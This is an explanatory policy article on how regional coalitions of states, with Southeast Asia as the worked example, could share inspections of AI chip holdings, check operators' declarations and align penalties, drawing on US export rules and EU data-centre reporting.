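# Regional coalitions for governing AI computing power: shared inspections and aligned penalties

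## What regional coalitions for compute would do, and why they are proposed

A regional coalition for compute is a group of neighbouring or allied states that agree on common rules for AI hardware and a shared way to enforce them. Members would coordinate inspections, check what companies report about their AI chips, and punish false reports in comparable ways. The idea is part of compute governance, which tries to steer AI development through the hardware it runs on. No regional body is publicly known to inspect AI chip stocks, and international proposals in the field are generally still concepts or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

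### Why governments look at chips

Compute means the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware is AI chips, which are processors built for the purpose. Analysts usually compare chips to Nvidia's H100, converting them into "H100-equivalents" based on their performance. The work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risk.

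Training compute, measured in FLOP, can be roughly converted into a number of chips and the time they run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a cluster achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 take about nine and a half months. A rule about powerful models therefore applies, roughly, to whoever holds thousands of chips.

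*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case that governments could use compute to see what developers are doing, direct resources to beneficial work and enforce restrictions. It also warns that badly scoped rules could harm privacy and the economy and centralise power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives the physical reasons for governing compute. Large AI projects need data centres, which take up space and draw power. Officials can measure the hardware and keep it from a particular buyer, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy without removing the original.

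Chips are easier to count than files, but they are still hard to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used data from the research group Epoch AI to assess how much public information reveals about them. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million to a named owner, but the large facilities it had located held only 15% of the total. The total counts H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million of those. The ownership figures are themselves estimates, which Epoch AI builds mainly from vendors' revenue, average prices and company disclosures. Ownership coverage looks this good partly because five American companies own 71% of the compute in Epoch AI's data. Much less is known about the many smaller owners.

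Locating the chips is the harder part. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. In the one open analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Satellites would probably miss a 1,000-chip site, which by the arithmetic above could still cross the EU's threshold within a year. This is why there is interest in requiring operators to report the chips they hold and in inspecting sites in person.

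### Where one state's rules stop

A government can send an inspector into a building in its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, which every state has. Laws that reach into other countries are harder to apply, and other governments contest them.

A reseller can ship servers out of a state's territory to a neighbour with looser rules. The UN brief notes that a developer can also rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction and use it over a network, which weakens controls that depend on tracing shipments. No chips cross the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Euronews' *US clamps down on chip 'loophole' in foreign access to advanced chips* (2026) reported that a US rule of November 2026 targets this kind of foreign remote access. The US has unusual leverage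 over chips abroad because its companies design most of them. A small state that wants to stop its own developers from renting in a neighbouring country lacks that leverage and needs the neighbour's help. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that territorial restrictions on running AI models likewise work across borders only if the states on the other side cooperate.

### The proposal and what it leaves open

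The suggestion for regional coalitions comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a paper written through the research programme AI Safety Camp. The paper describes a global "Compute Pause Button", a set of eleven mechanisms that would let governments halt training runs above a threshold. One mechanism is a registry to which chipmakers, fabrication plants and semiconductor suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. The passage on enforcing the registry has one sentence about regional coalitions: they "could reinforce enforcement by coordinating inspections, verifying local reporting, and aligning penalties". The example given is "ASEAN's Compute South" (ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations).

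The surrounding text is more specific about the registry than about the coalitions. Penalties for misreporting could include loss of export privileges, exclusion from markets, or substantial fines. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits and compare registry entries with factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. But an international body or national regulators would appoint the inspectors, so it is unclear whether a regional coalition would have its own staff. Al Ramiah and colleagues name no members beyond the ASEAN example and give no criteria for choosing them. They also don't specify a budget, legal powers, or a procedure for when members disagree about whether a breach took place. "Aligning penalties" could mean identical fines, a common minimum, or only an agreement that each member will impose some fine.

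The registry also fits the example poorly, because it binds firms that make and sell chips, whereas Southeast Asia matters in the current disputes largely for the data centres it hosts. Al Ramiah and colleagues cover finished chips under a separate chain-of-custody system, with checks by national customs agencies and certified auditors. A coalition of host countries would have to take most of its duties from that part of the paper. These are not serious faults in a paper about a global regime, which explicitly does not assume that political will or institutions are ready. But they leave the regional idea as a suggestion, and anyone who wants a design has to find its components elsewhere.

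### What "Compute South" means

Al Ramiah and colleagues use the phrase "Compute South" without defining it or citing a source. It most likely comes from the study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who use it for a class of countries. It is not the name of an ASEAN programme.

Lehdonvirta and his colleagues went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and listed every "cloud region" on offer in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose by location. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries and recorded which Nvidia chips each one offered. The Compute North consists of the United States, China and 15 other countries with at least one region offering the A100 or the newer H100, the chips most useful for training. The Compute South consists of the 13 countries that offered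 only the older V100, which is adequate for running finished models. Everywhere else is Compute Desert. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the terms are just an analogy, meant to draw attention to global divisions.

ASEAN's members fall into all three classes. Five of them appear in the census:

| Country | Cloud regions | Regions with AI chips | Best chip on offer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | A100 | North |
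| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | V100 | South |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 | V100 | South |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | V100 | South |
| Philippines | 1 | 0 | none | Desert |

The remaining members had no cloud region from any of the six companies, so they are in the Desert too. The Compute South includes Argentina, Switzerland and Taiwan. Taiwan shows most clearly that the class is not a political bloc. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is in the Compute South because its only cloud region offered nothing newer than a V100.

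The census has limits that matter for planning inspections. It counts regions, not the number of chips in each one, which cloud companies treat as highly confidential. It leaves out private clusters, smaller providers and Google's own AI chips. It is also three years old, and the market is changing fast. Malaysia had one modest region in 2023, but according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), it has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, so its place in the table has very probably changed.

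### Three jobs under one name

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish governance (setting rules), enforcement (securing compliance) and verification (checking whether compliance occurred). Their sentence on coalitions appears under enforcement, although two of the three tasks it lists are checks. It also omits a task that any group of states would face, which is checking on each other.

Suppose four neighbouring states, A, B, C and D, form a coalition, and an operator in State B declares 10,000 AI chips but has 12,000 in its data centres.

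Verifying the operator's report means finding the other 2,000, either by comparing the declaration with invoices and power bills or by walking through the halls and counting.

Verifying State B's supervision means checking whether B's own regulator visits sites, whether its staff can tell one server from another, and whether it would report bad news about a company that the government had courted for years. This check can reveal a failure even when every operator is honest, because a regulator that never inspects will report no violations regardless of what is in the building.

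Punishing a breach requires legal authority to decide that an operator broke a rule and to impose a penalty that will survive an appeal. Inspectors often lack that authority. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not wield export controls. Those belong to states and groups of supplier states. A body for compute would likewise depend on its members to act.

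Much of the technical work does not address how an agreement would be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, say they do not model how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what response should follow when someone detects a violation. Better chip-counting will not answer either question.

### The case for acting regionally

Neighbouring states share trade routes, so the evidence of a diversion can be split between them. A diversion is the movement of chips, or of access to them, to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. If State A's customs office records 2,000 chips leaving for State B, and the operator in State B never declares them, comparing the two governments' records would reveal a possible diversion. A global registry could also make this comparison, but four customs offices that already deal with each other can start sooner and with less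 diplomacy.

Pooling inspectors saves money, and without it small states may not carry out inspections at all. Suppose the invented coalition has 20 large sites, with six in State A, ten in B, three in C and one in D. Each site gets two visits a year, and each visit takes a team of four specialists five working days, or 20 person-days. The programme then needs 800 person-days a year, which is four inspectors working 200 days each. If the states acted alone, each would still need a full team of four, so the region would employ 16 inspectors, and State D's team would have work for only 40 of its 800 person-days. A real inspectorate would want some slack for illness and short-notice visits, but even with six or eight inspectors the pool would cost at most half as much as separate teams.

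Shared checking can also make technical evidence more useful. Some proposals rely on cryptographic attestation, in which hardware produces a signed digital statement about what it is or what it has been doing. *Beyond Training* argues that one regulator gains little from a statement it must verify alone, but that states can use the same statement across borders if they agree on a common verifying authority and accept each other's attestations.

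Regional coalitions are also proposed to stop countries from undercutting each other's rules. *AI Governance Day*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, observes that international cooperation lowers the risk of compute providers and AI developers moving to places with less oversight. A government competing for data centres has reason to worry that strict inspections will send the next project to a neighbouring country. Aligned penalties would remove part of the incentive to move.

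A regional coalition would solve only part of this problem, because an operator can leave the region altogether. The cloud study suggests that leaving is easier for operators that train AI than for those that serve users. Its interviewees explained that services such as voice assistants work less well when the server is far from the user, so companies place that capacity nearby. Developers could usually send training to American data centres with no significant loss of performance. A regional coalition would therefore have more control over the machines that run AI for its own population than over the large training runs that worry Al Ramiah and colleagues most. This limit seems to me too easy to overlook in a proposal whose purpose is to stop training.

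### The case against

The neighbours who would share inspectors also compete for the same investment, and outside powers put pressure on all of them. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that Southeast Asia has drawn billions of dollars in pledges from both American and Chinese technology giants. When Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, Singapore raised the matter directly with US authorities, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Inspections would also raise security concerns. The UN brief notes that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, and a joint team would give those facts to several governments at once.

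A region's common institutions may be too weak to run shared inspections and align penalties. ASEAN is a bloc for economic integration and regional development. Its main text on AI so far is a 2024 guide with seven principles for organisations and governments to adopt, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore plans to use its turn as ASEAN chair to promote wider AI adoption, shared tools and easier data flows. Sending inspectors into a member's data centres would be a different kind of task. Europe's common institutions are much stronger, so this objection applies more to particular regions than to the idea itself.

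The hardest objection to answer is that the chips come from outside most of the regions that might form a coalition. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the loss of export privileges as a penalty, but it is most effective when the exporter's government imposes it, and in most regions that government would be outside the coalition. Host states can still fine the operators of data centers on their territory, cut the power or close the sites. Those powers are considerable over a company that has already spent a billion dollars on one site, but of little use against a company that has not yet built there.

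A coalition would also need information from outsiders. To judge whether its members' declarations are complete, it has to know how many chips went into the region, and the sellers hold those records. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) proposed a registry open to all countries, in which owners of large clusters would report the clusters' location and capacity and any transfer to a non-member state. The registry would supply much of the information a regional body lacks. Without it, the coalition would have to ask chip companies and exporting governments for their sales figures, and they could refuse.

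## Choosing the members and the powers they hand over

Even if a coalition depends on outsiders for chips and sales records, its members decide how much authority to give the regional body. It could be anything from a regular meeting of officials to an institution that can give companies orders their own governments cannot cancel. This choice also affects who will join, because a government willing to attend meetings may refuse to let a neighbour's inspectors into a data centre.

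### Three designs

Suppose an operator in State B of the invented coalition has declared 10,000 chips but holds 12,000, and State A's customs records show the undeclared 2,000 leaving for State B. The coalition's design determines what happens next.

Under **consultation among governments**, officials from State A raise the discrepancy with their counterparts in State B. State B's regulator decides whether to visit the site, and it can reply that the matter is closed. The regional body can convene meetings and publish guidance, but it cannot give orders. The main advantage of consultation is speed, since no parliament has to ratify a guideline and officials can rewrite one that turns out badly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says ASEAN's voluntary approach to AI is flexible and gives less developed members time to catch up. But consultation is weakest when State B's government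 would rather not know about a problem, which is also when the coalition most needs it to work.

A **treaty body with defined inspection rights** uses powers that members list and agree in advance. The treaty might let inspectors visit each declared site twice a year, count servers but not copy customers' data, and demand entry to a suspected undeclared site after a vote. State B consented to inspections when it joined, so refusing a visit would breach the treaty. The body directs its orders to governments, not operators. It can find that State B failed to supervise the operator and require State B to correct this, but any fine on the operator comes from State B's regulator under State B's law. Governments can see what they are giving up before they sign, and a small state gains a right to look inside a larger neighbour's data centres that it would probably never get by asking. The drawbacks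 are that the treaty takes a long time to negotiate and a member may still ignore a finding against it.

A **supranational body** can directly order the operator to open the building, correct the declaration and pay a fine. State B's government has no veto, though the operator can appeal to a common court. The European Commission already has such powers in competition law, where it can inspect a company's premises and fine it. This design deals best with a regulator that has reasons to be lenient, and because a single authority sets the fines, operators can't look for a milder jurisdiction. It also needs a shared court and members that obey it. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies only two regional frameworks for AI, the EU's and ASEAN's. Even in the EU, national authorities enforce much of the AI Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose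 models.

Coalition members might accept treaty inspections for their largest sites and keep consultation for everything else, which would limit their loss of control to a few dozen buildings.

### Southeast Asia before the November rule

Malaysia acted first in the region. In July 2025 it began to require a Strategic Trade Permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to Gerald Mako's *The US-China AI Chip War* in Fulcrum. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The permit therefore did not apply to a Chinese developer who rented, over a network, chips that stayed in Malaysia.

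Renting computing power was also generally outside US controls at the time. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which US officials concluded that export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. Southeast Asia built much of its data centre business while that interpretation stood. CSIS cites a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation reporting that Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models on the chips there.

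In May 2026, according to Fulcrum, US authorities publicly accused a Bangkok firm of helping to send billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The accusation, which remains unproven, was also awkward for the Thai government because the firm had ties to the national AI programme.

The Megaspeed affair is more useful for deciding who should belong to a coalition. Megaspeed is a cloud company with headquarters in Singapore, and US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents data centre space. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Singapore's government investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. In Indonesia, officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry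 the FBI had requested, and Ang reports that they found unused server racks with the chips missing. Mustaffa reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that the US put Megaspeed and six related entities across Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026.

Each government thus had part of the evidence. Singapore's officials could examine the export papers, Malaysia's could check what had arrived, and Indonesia's found the empty racks. This suggests that a coalition should include the states where companies buy, ship, install and rent out the chips. In this region that means at least Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Smugglers could still turn to a fifth country, so the coalition would need a way to admit new members quickly.

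### The US rule of November 2026

The US then set conditions for all four at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced a new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release dated 15 November. (Under an executive order, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) The rule is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the public can still comment. It took effect on 19 November, and the comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

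Under the first licensing requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and companies need one to transfer chips within those countries. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the five as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and allows the Secretary of Commerce to add other countries.

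Under this part of the rule, chips need no licence if they are for a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States and the transaction is reported. Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must report it, and Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building there has to apply for one.

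The second requirement depends on who will use the chips, and it applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Sites networked to operate as a single data centre count together towards the threshold, so an operator cannot stay below it by splitting the work between two buildings.

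An operator that bought chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later wants to give a Chinese company access above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one if they want to continue. Systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Officials will decide applications case by case.

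The bureau also said it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. In a regional coalition, the members would agree on reporting duties and consequences for lax states. Here the US has imposed its own version of both, and the host states can influence it only by commenting and lobbying.

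### Four replies and a possible law

The four Southeast Asian governments answered separately. According to Ang, Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other states' laws. It also wanted access to advanced chips in return. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries were exploring ways to secure "trusted access" to them for Singapore's companies and for legitimate businesses operating there. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country had prepared for the rule, did not want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects.

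Malaysia's position changed the most. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". On 13 November his ministry announced checks with customs on whether any imported chips had been re-exported, and denied having cleared anyone. By 18 November, according to Reuters, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix and Johari was telling data centre operators to comply with the US rule. He also planned to ask Washington how licensing would work and what it meant for services to third parties. After the 24 November blacklisting, according to Mustaffa, the ministry had the country's investment agency tell operators not to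 host, lease space to or serve the seven entities.

Johari's remark about the law describes a real gap, because a government can ask companies to cooperate but has little to enforce without a legal duty to report chips or tenants. The same day, he also said that Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government expects those applying to build data centres to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of AI chips they will bring in. This would be close to a national declaration for new sites, but the list as reported does not mention tenants, and the disputes with Washington are largely about them.

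Malaysia was already preparing a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, which ministers expect to go to the cabinet in 2027. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) says the bill aims to manage energy and water and make sure that investment benefits the local digital economy. It is unclear whether the provisions on chips would go into this bill or a separate one.

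### Why ASEAN has not answered as a bloc

ASEAN's leaders closed their summit in Manila on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. The bloc decides by consensus, so a single government can stall a common position. The rule names four of ASEAN's eleven members as diversion risks. The other seven have less reason to put political effort into the matter, and some might hope to attract projects that the four lose.

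Even with a common position, ASEAN would have had little to enforce. CSIS points out that the bloc's AI guide is voluntary and does not override national law, in keeping with its policy of not interfering in members' affairs. The Lowy Institute finds that ASEAN's enforcement powers are limited, despite its growing influence. Of the three designs, ASEAN practises consultation, and adopting either of the others would mean changing a habit its members value.

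Such a change is harder because stricter inspection is a bigger risk for a government that relies heavily on one industry for investment. Data centre and cloud projects accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. In 2021 the share for data centres was 0.4%, according to Teoh.

Washington's other trade measures may also divide members. Mari Elka Pangestu and Liew Chin Tong note in The Straits Times' *ASEAN must turn declarations into regional resilience* (2026) that six ASEAN states face proposed US tariffs of up to 18%, and higher rates if they have no trade deal. That gives each government a reason to bargain for itself.

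Members also differ in what they could contribute. In a ranking of governments' readiness for AI cited by CSIS, Singapore is 2nd, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. The ranking is only a rough guide to whether a state could inspect a data centre. Tracing a tenant's owners may be harder than counting its chips. Mako describes Chinese technology firms with several layers of holding companies, often registered in places such as the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, and structures that change with each merger. He concludes in Fulcrum that the real constraint for many governments in the region is institutional capacity, not political will. Malaysia's case suggests that will matters too. Over two weeks in November, its government took a much firmer line after the US had acted, although its regulators' skills had presumably not changed.

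### The case for coordinating, and the steps so far

Mako argues that by coordinating regionally on export controls, governments could avoid "being played off against each other by external powers". If Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia each negotiate separately with Washington, it can tell each one that a neighbour has already conceded more. Pangestu and Liew make the point more broadly in The Straits Times, calling the bloc's collective voice its greatest asset. The argument in CSIS is that uneven oversight of data centres creates loopholes, because outsiders can pick the most permissive country. Governments need only consult each other to form a common negotiating position, but to close loopholes they must all enforce similar rules and have some way of knowing whether each member does.

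Governments in the region cooperate to some extent in practice, but mostly through the US. US Commerce agents and Singapore's law enforcement jointly inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025, according to a US government statement quoted by ABC News. The raid in Indonesia also followed a US request. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was working closely with Singapore and the US to strengthen safeguards against chip smuggling. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that neither country had made a formal request about Megaspeed. Singapore's authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the US in their 2025 investigation, as Teoh reports.

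These contacts fall short of even the first design. Consultation would give Malaysia and Singapore a standing channel for comparing export and import records, without waiting for a request or for an American agency to take an interest. The Lowy Institute suggests a regional review mechanism as the first step towards putting ASEAN's voluntary AI principles into practice, along with national AI offices and technical help and funding for weaker members. That proposal covers AI policy in general. A review limited to chip records among four states would be smaller and could begin without the other seven ASEAN members.

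### A treaty drafted for the purpose

By contrast, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, started from the task and drafted institutions to fit it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research. A coalition led by the United States and China would uphold it by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

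The draft gives political decisions to an executive council and monitoring to a separate technical body. This separation would also help a regional coalition. Inspectors who report that State B's largest operator has 2,000 undeclared chips should not also have to weigh how the finding will affect a trade negotiation. If the council decides not to act, its members at least have to make that decision knowing what the inspectors found.

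The draft also provides for parallel verification, in which the United States and China each run their own checks alongside the shared body's. The two rivals have good reason to want this, since neither would trust its security to inspectors the other might have influenced. But it would require much more work from a small coalition. If all four states in the invented coalition insisted on checking all 20 sites themselves, the total would rise from 800 person-days a year to 3,200, and the region would need as many inspectors as with no pooling. A less labor-intensive safeguard would be to put inspectors from at least two states on every team and let any member send an observer.

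The larger difference is that a coalition led by the United States could make access to AI chips depend on joining. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia could adopt the same council and technical body, but they would still have to ask the US government for chips. The MIRI draft is therefore a better guide to how a regional body would organise itself than to how it would attract members.

### What would make a state with many data centres join

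The state a coalition most needs also has the most to lose. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand it is above 45%. The wide range is a reason for declarations, because no public data exist and the governments may not know the answer either.

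Access to chips is the most obvious reward for joining, but its size depends on how many customers a member must turn away. Suppose companies in State B want to order 50,000 chips next year. If State B stays out, the exporting country approves half the orders, so 25,000 chips arrive. If it joins, the exporter approves 90%, but State B must turn away customers whom the coalition's rules exclude. If those customers account for 30% of the orders, 35,000 remain and 31,500 chips arrive, so State B gains by joining. If they account for 45%, only 24,750 arrive, and State B does slightly better outside. In general, joining brings in more chips when the approval rate inside, multiplied by the share of orders that remains, exceeds the approval rate outside.

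The November rule changes this calculation because it requires a licence for serving Chinese companies above the threshold from a data centre anywhere. State B therefore risks losing those customers whether or not it joins. If it would lose all of them either way, any improvement in the approval rate makes membership worthwhile. By restricting the trade for everyone, the US has reduced the business a state would lose by joining a regional coalition, presumably without intending to.

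But Washington has not publicly offered better treatment to members of any such coalition, and its recent conduct gives host states reason to doubt that strict enforcement would earn it. Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025, before its neighbours acted, and Singapore already had what Fulcrum describes as robust export controls. Yet both are among the five countries that now need licences. The exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of how well the host state supervises it. A coalition could reasonably ask for a second exemption, covering companies of any nationality that its inspectors have checked. This would give Singapore much of the "trusted access" that its ministries are seeking.

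Lenders might value such an arrangement even before Washington agreed to it. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said that no lender would deal with a company once the US had opened a probe into it. A property consultant quoted by Mustaffa expects projects with no clear way to comply with US rules to struggle to get funding. A credible inspection report would give a bank something to rely on besides the operator's word, although it would not amount to a licence.

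Membership also creates political difficulties. China and Singapore were Malaysia's joint second-largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM38 billion each, behind the United States with about RM60 billion. Malaysia's government would find it hard to justify to Beijing a coalition that existed to enforce American rules against Chinese customers. A coalition that required every operator to declare its chips and tenants, whatever their nationality, would be easier to defend but less valuable to Washington. The members would have to choose between these purposes early, because the same inspectors could serve either one and operators will want to know who will see the inspection results.

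A promise of chips also has to last longer than a data centre takes to build. The US published a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It announced the scheme's withdrawal four months later without having enforced it, and formally rescinded it in the November rule. That rule is open to comment, and Garcia Herrero expects its future to depend on talks between the US and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. A government makes a poor bargain if it gives foreign inspectors a permanent right of entry in exchange for a concession the exporter can cancel in a year.

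Exchanging the two in stages would reduce that risk. State B could open two of its ten large sites to inspection, and the exporting government could then clear a first batch of 10,000 chips. It would clear another batch each time State B opened two more sites. The treaty would let State B suspend inspections if the exporting government stopped approving orders, and that government would want a matching right to stop deliveries if State B refused inspections.

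## Deciding what must be reported

Before inspectors enter State B's first two sites, they need a declaration to compare with what they find. A declaration is a report by an operator or a state of the chips, sites or uses that the rules cover. The coalition has to decide what operators should count, how large a holding must be reported, who files the report and how often, and which sites are exempt. The EU made similar choices when it required large data centres to report their energy and water use to a common database from 2024. That database is the closest working precedent, although it was not designed to find AI chips.

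### What to count

An inspector can check the number of chips by walking through a building, but a plain count gives a V100 the same weight as an H100, which has about eight times the performance. US export rules solve this with "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Declarations should also cover uninstalled chips, because otherwise an operator could leave out thousands by keeping them in a warehouse.

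Electricity is easier to measure from outside because the utility already meters it, but a meter reading does not show how much goes to AI chips rather than ordinary servers. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* puts the EU's data centre capacity at 12 gigawatts in 2025. An H100 needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. If H100s used all 12 gigawatts, the EU would have 9.6 million of them, or nearly half the world's AI computing power. That estimate is implausible, and it cannot be corrected using the power figure alone.

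Training runs are closest to what rules on powerful models are meant to control, but the developer holds the records, and an inspector can't tell by looking at a chip what it was used for last month. A company that rents out its machines may not know what its customers are training either.

The US government is currently most concerned with customers, and a chip count does not show who uses the chips over a network. A list of direct customers would not be enough. The US rule also covers computing power that a Chinese company obtains through a third party, according to a South Korean news report, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Operators would have to ask resellers who their own customers are, and some resellers would refuse or lie.

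A coalition could reasonably base its declaration on chips, weighted by performance, and add each site's power capacity and largest customers. It could leave training runs to the laws that regulate developers, since developers have that information.

### What the EU collects, and what it received

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. That figure covers servers, storage and network equipment but not cooling. Operators give the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date. They also report its floor area, energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, storage capacity and data traffic. The reports go through a national scheme if the member state has one, and otherwise straight to the EU database.

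The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY prepared with two research institutes, describes the first round of reporting. Operators reported 770 data centres, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. In Germany they reported 335 of 456, in France 133 of 264, in Ireland 18 of 123 and in Sweden 7 of 103. Six states supplied no usable data. The deadline was September 2024, but reports were still arriving in June 2025.

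The 35% is the share of an estimated 2,199 data centres that reported, and because that estimate includes sites too small to have to report, it is not a compliance rate. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. If half of the 2,199 were that large, about 55% of those obliged to report did so; if all of them were, the figure would be 28%. The consultants could not determine the actual rate because no member state could say how many data centres it had. A coalition would therefore need a list of the data centres obliged to report before it could identify those that had not.

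The quality of the reports was also uneven. The consultants judged the data from 76.8% of the data centres reliable after checking whether the figures fell within plausible ranges. Some of the averages suggest that operators used the wrong units. The mean installed IT power was 17,075 kilowatts, yet the mean annual consumption of IT equipment is equivalent to a constant draw of only 1,764 kilowatts. The medians, 1,287 and 614 kilowatts, are much more believable. A few operators entering watts as kilowatts could have caused the difference. The database software had no automatic check for such errors, although the Commission plans to add one.

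### What the database omits about AI chips

The EU form has no field for the number or model of AI chips. The nearest item is server capacity, which operators calculate from standard benchmark results that manufacturers publish for their servers. If operators lack a figure for a server, the European Commission lets them estimate it from a table of ordinary processors. The consultants warned that this measure may not capture the performance of servers built around GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. It also leaves out much of the existing equipment, because the duty covers only equipment installed after 6 June 2024, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide by the European data centre industry's association (EUDCA).

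A data centre could therefore fill in every field correctly without revealing whether it held 10,000 H100s or none. An analyst who saw high power use on a small floor area might guess that the site held AI chips, but could not be sure.

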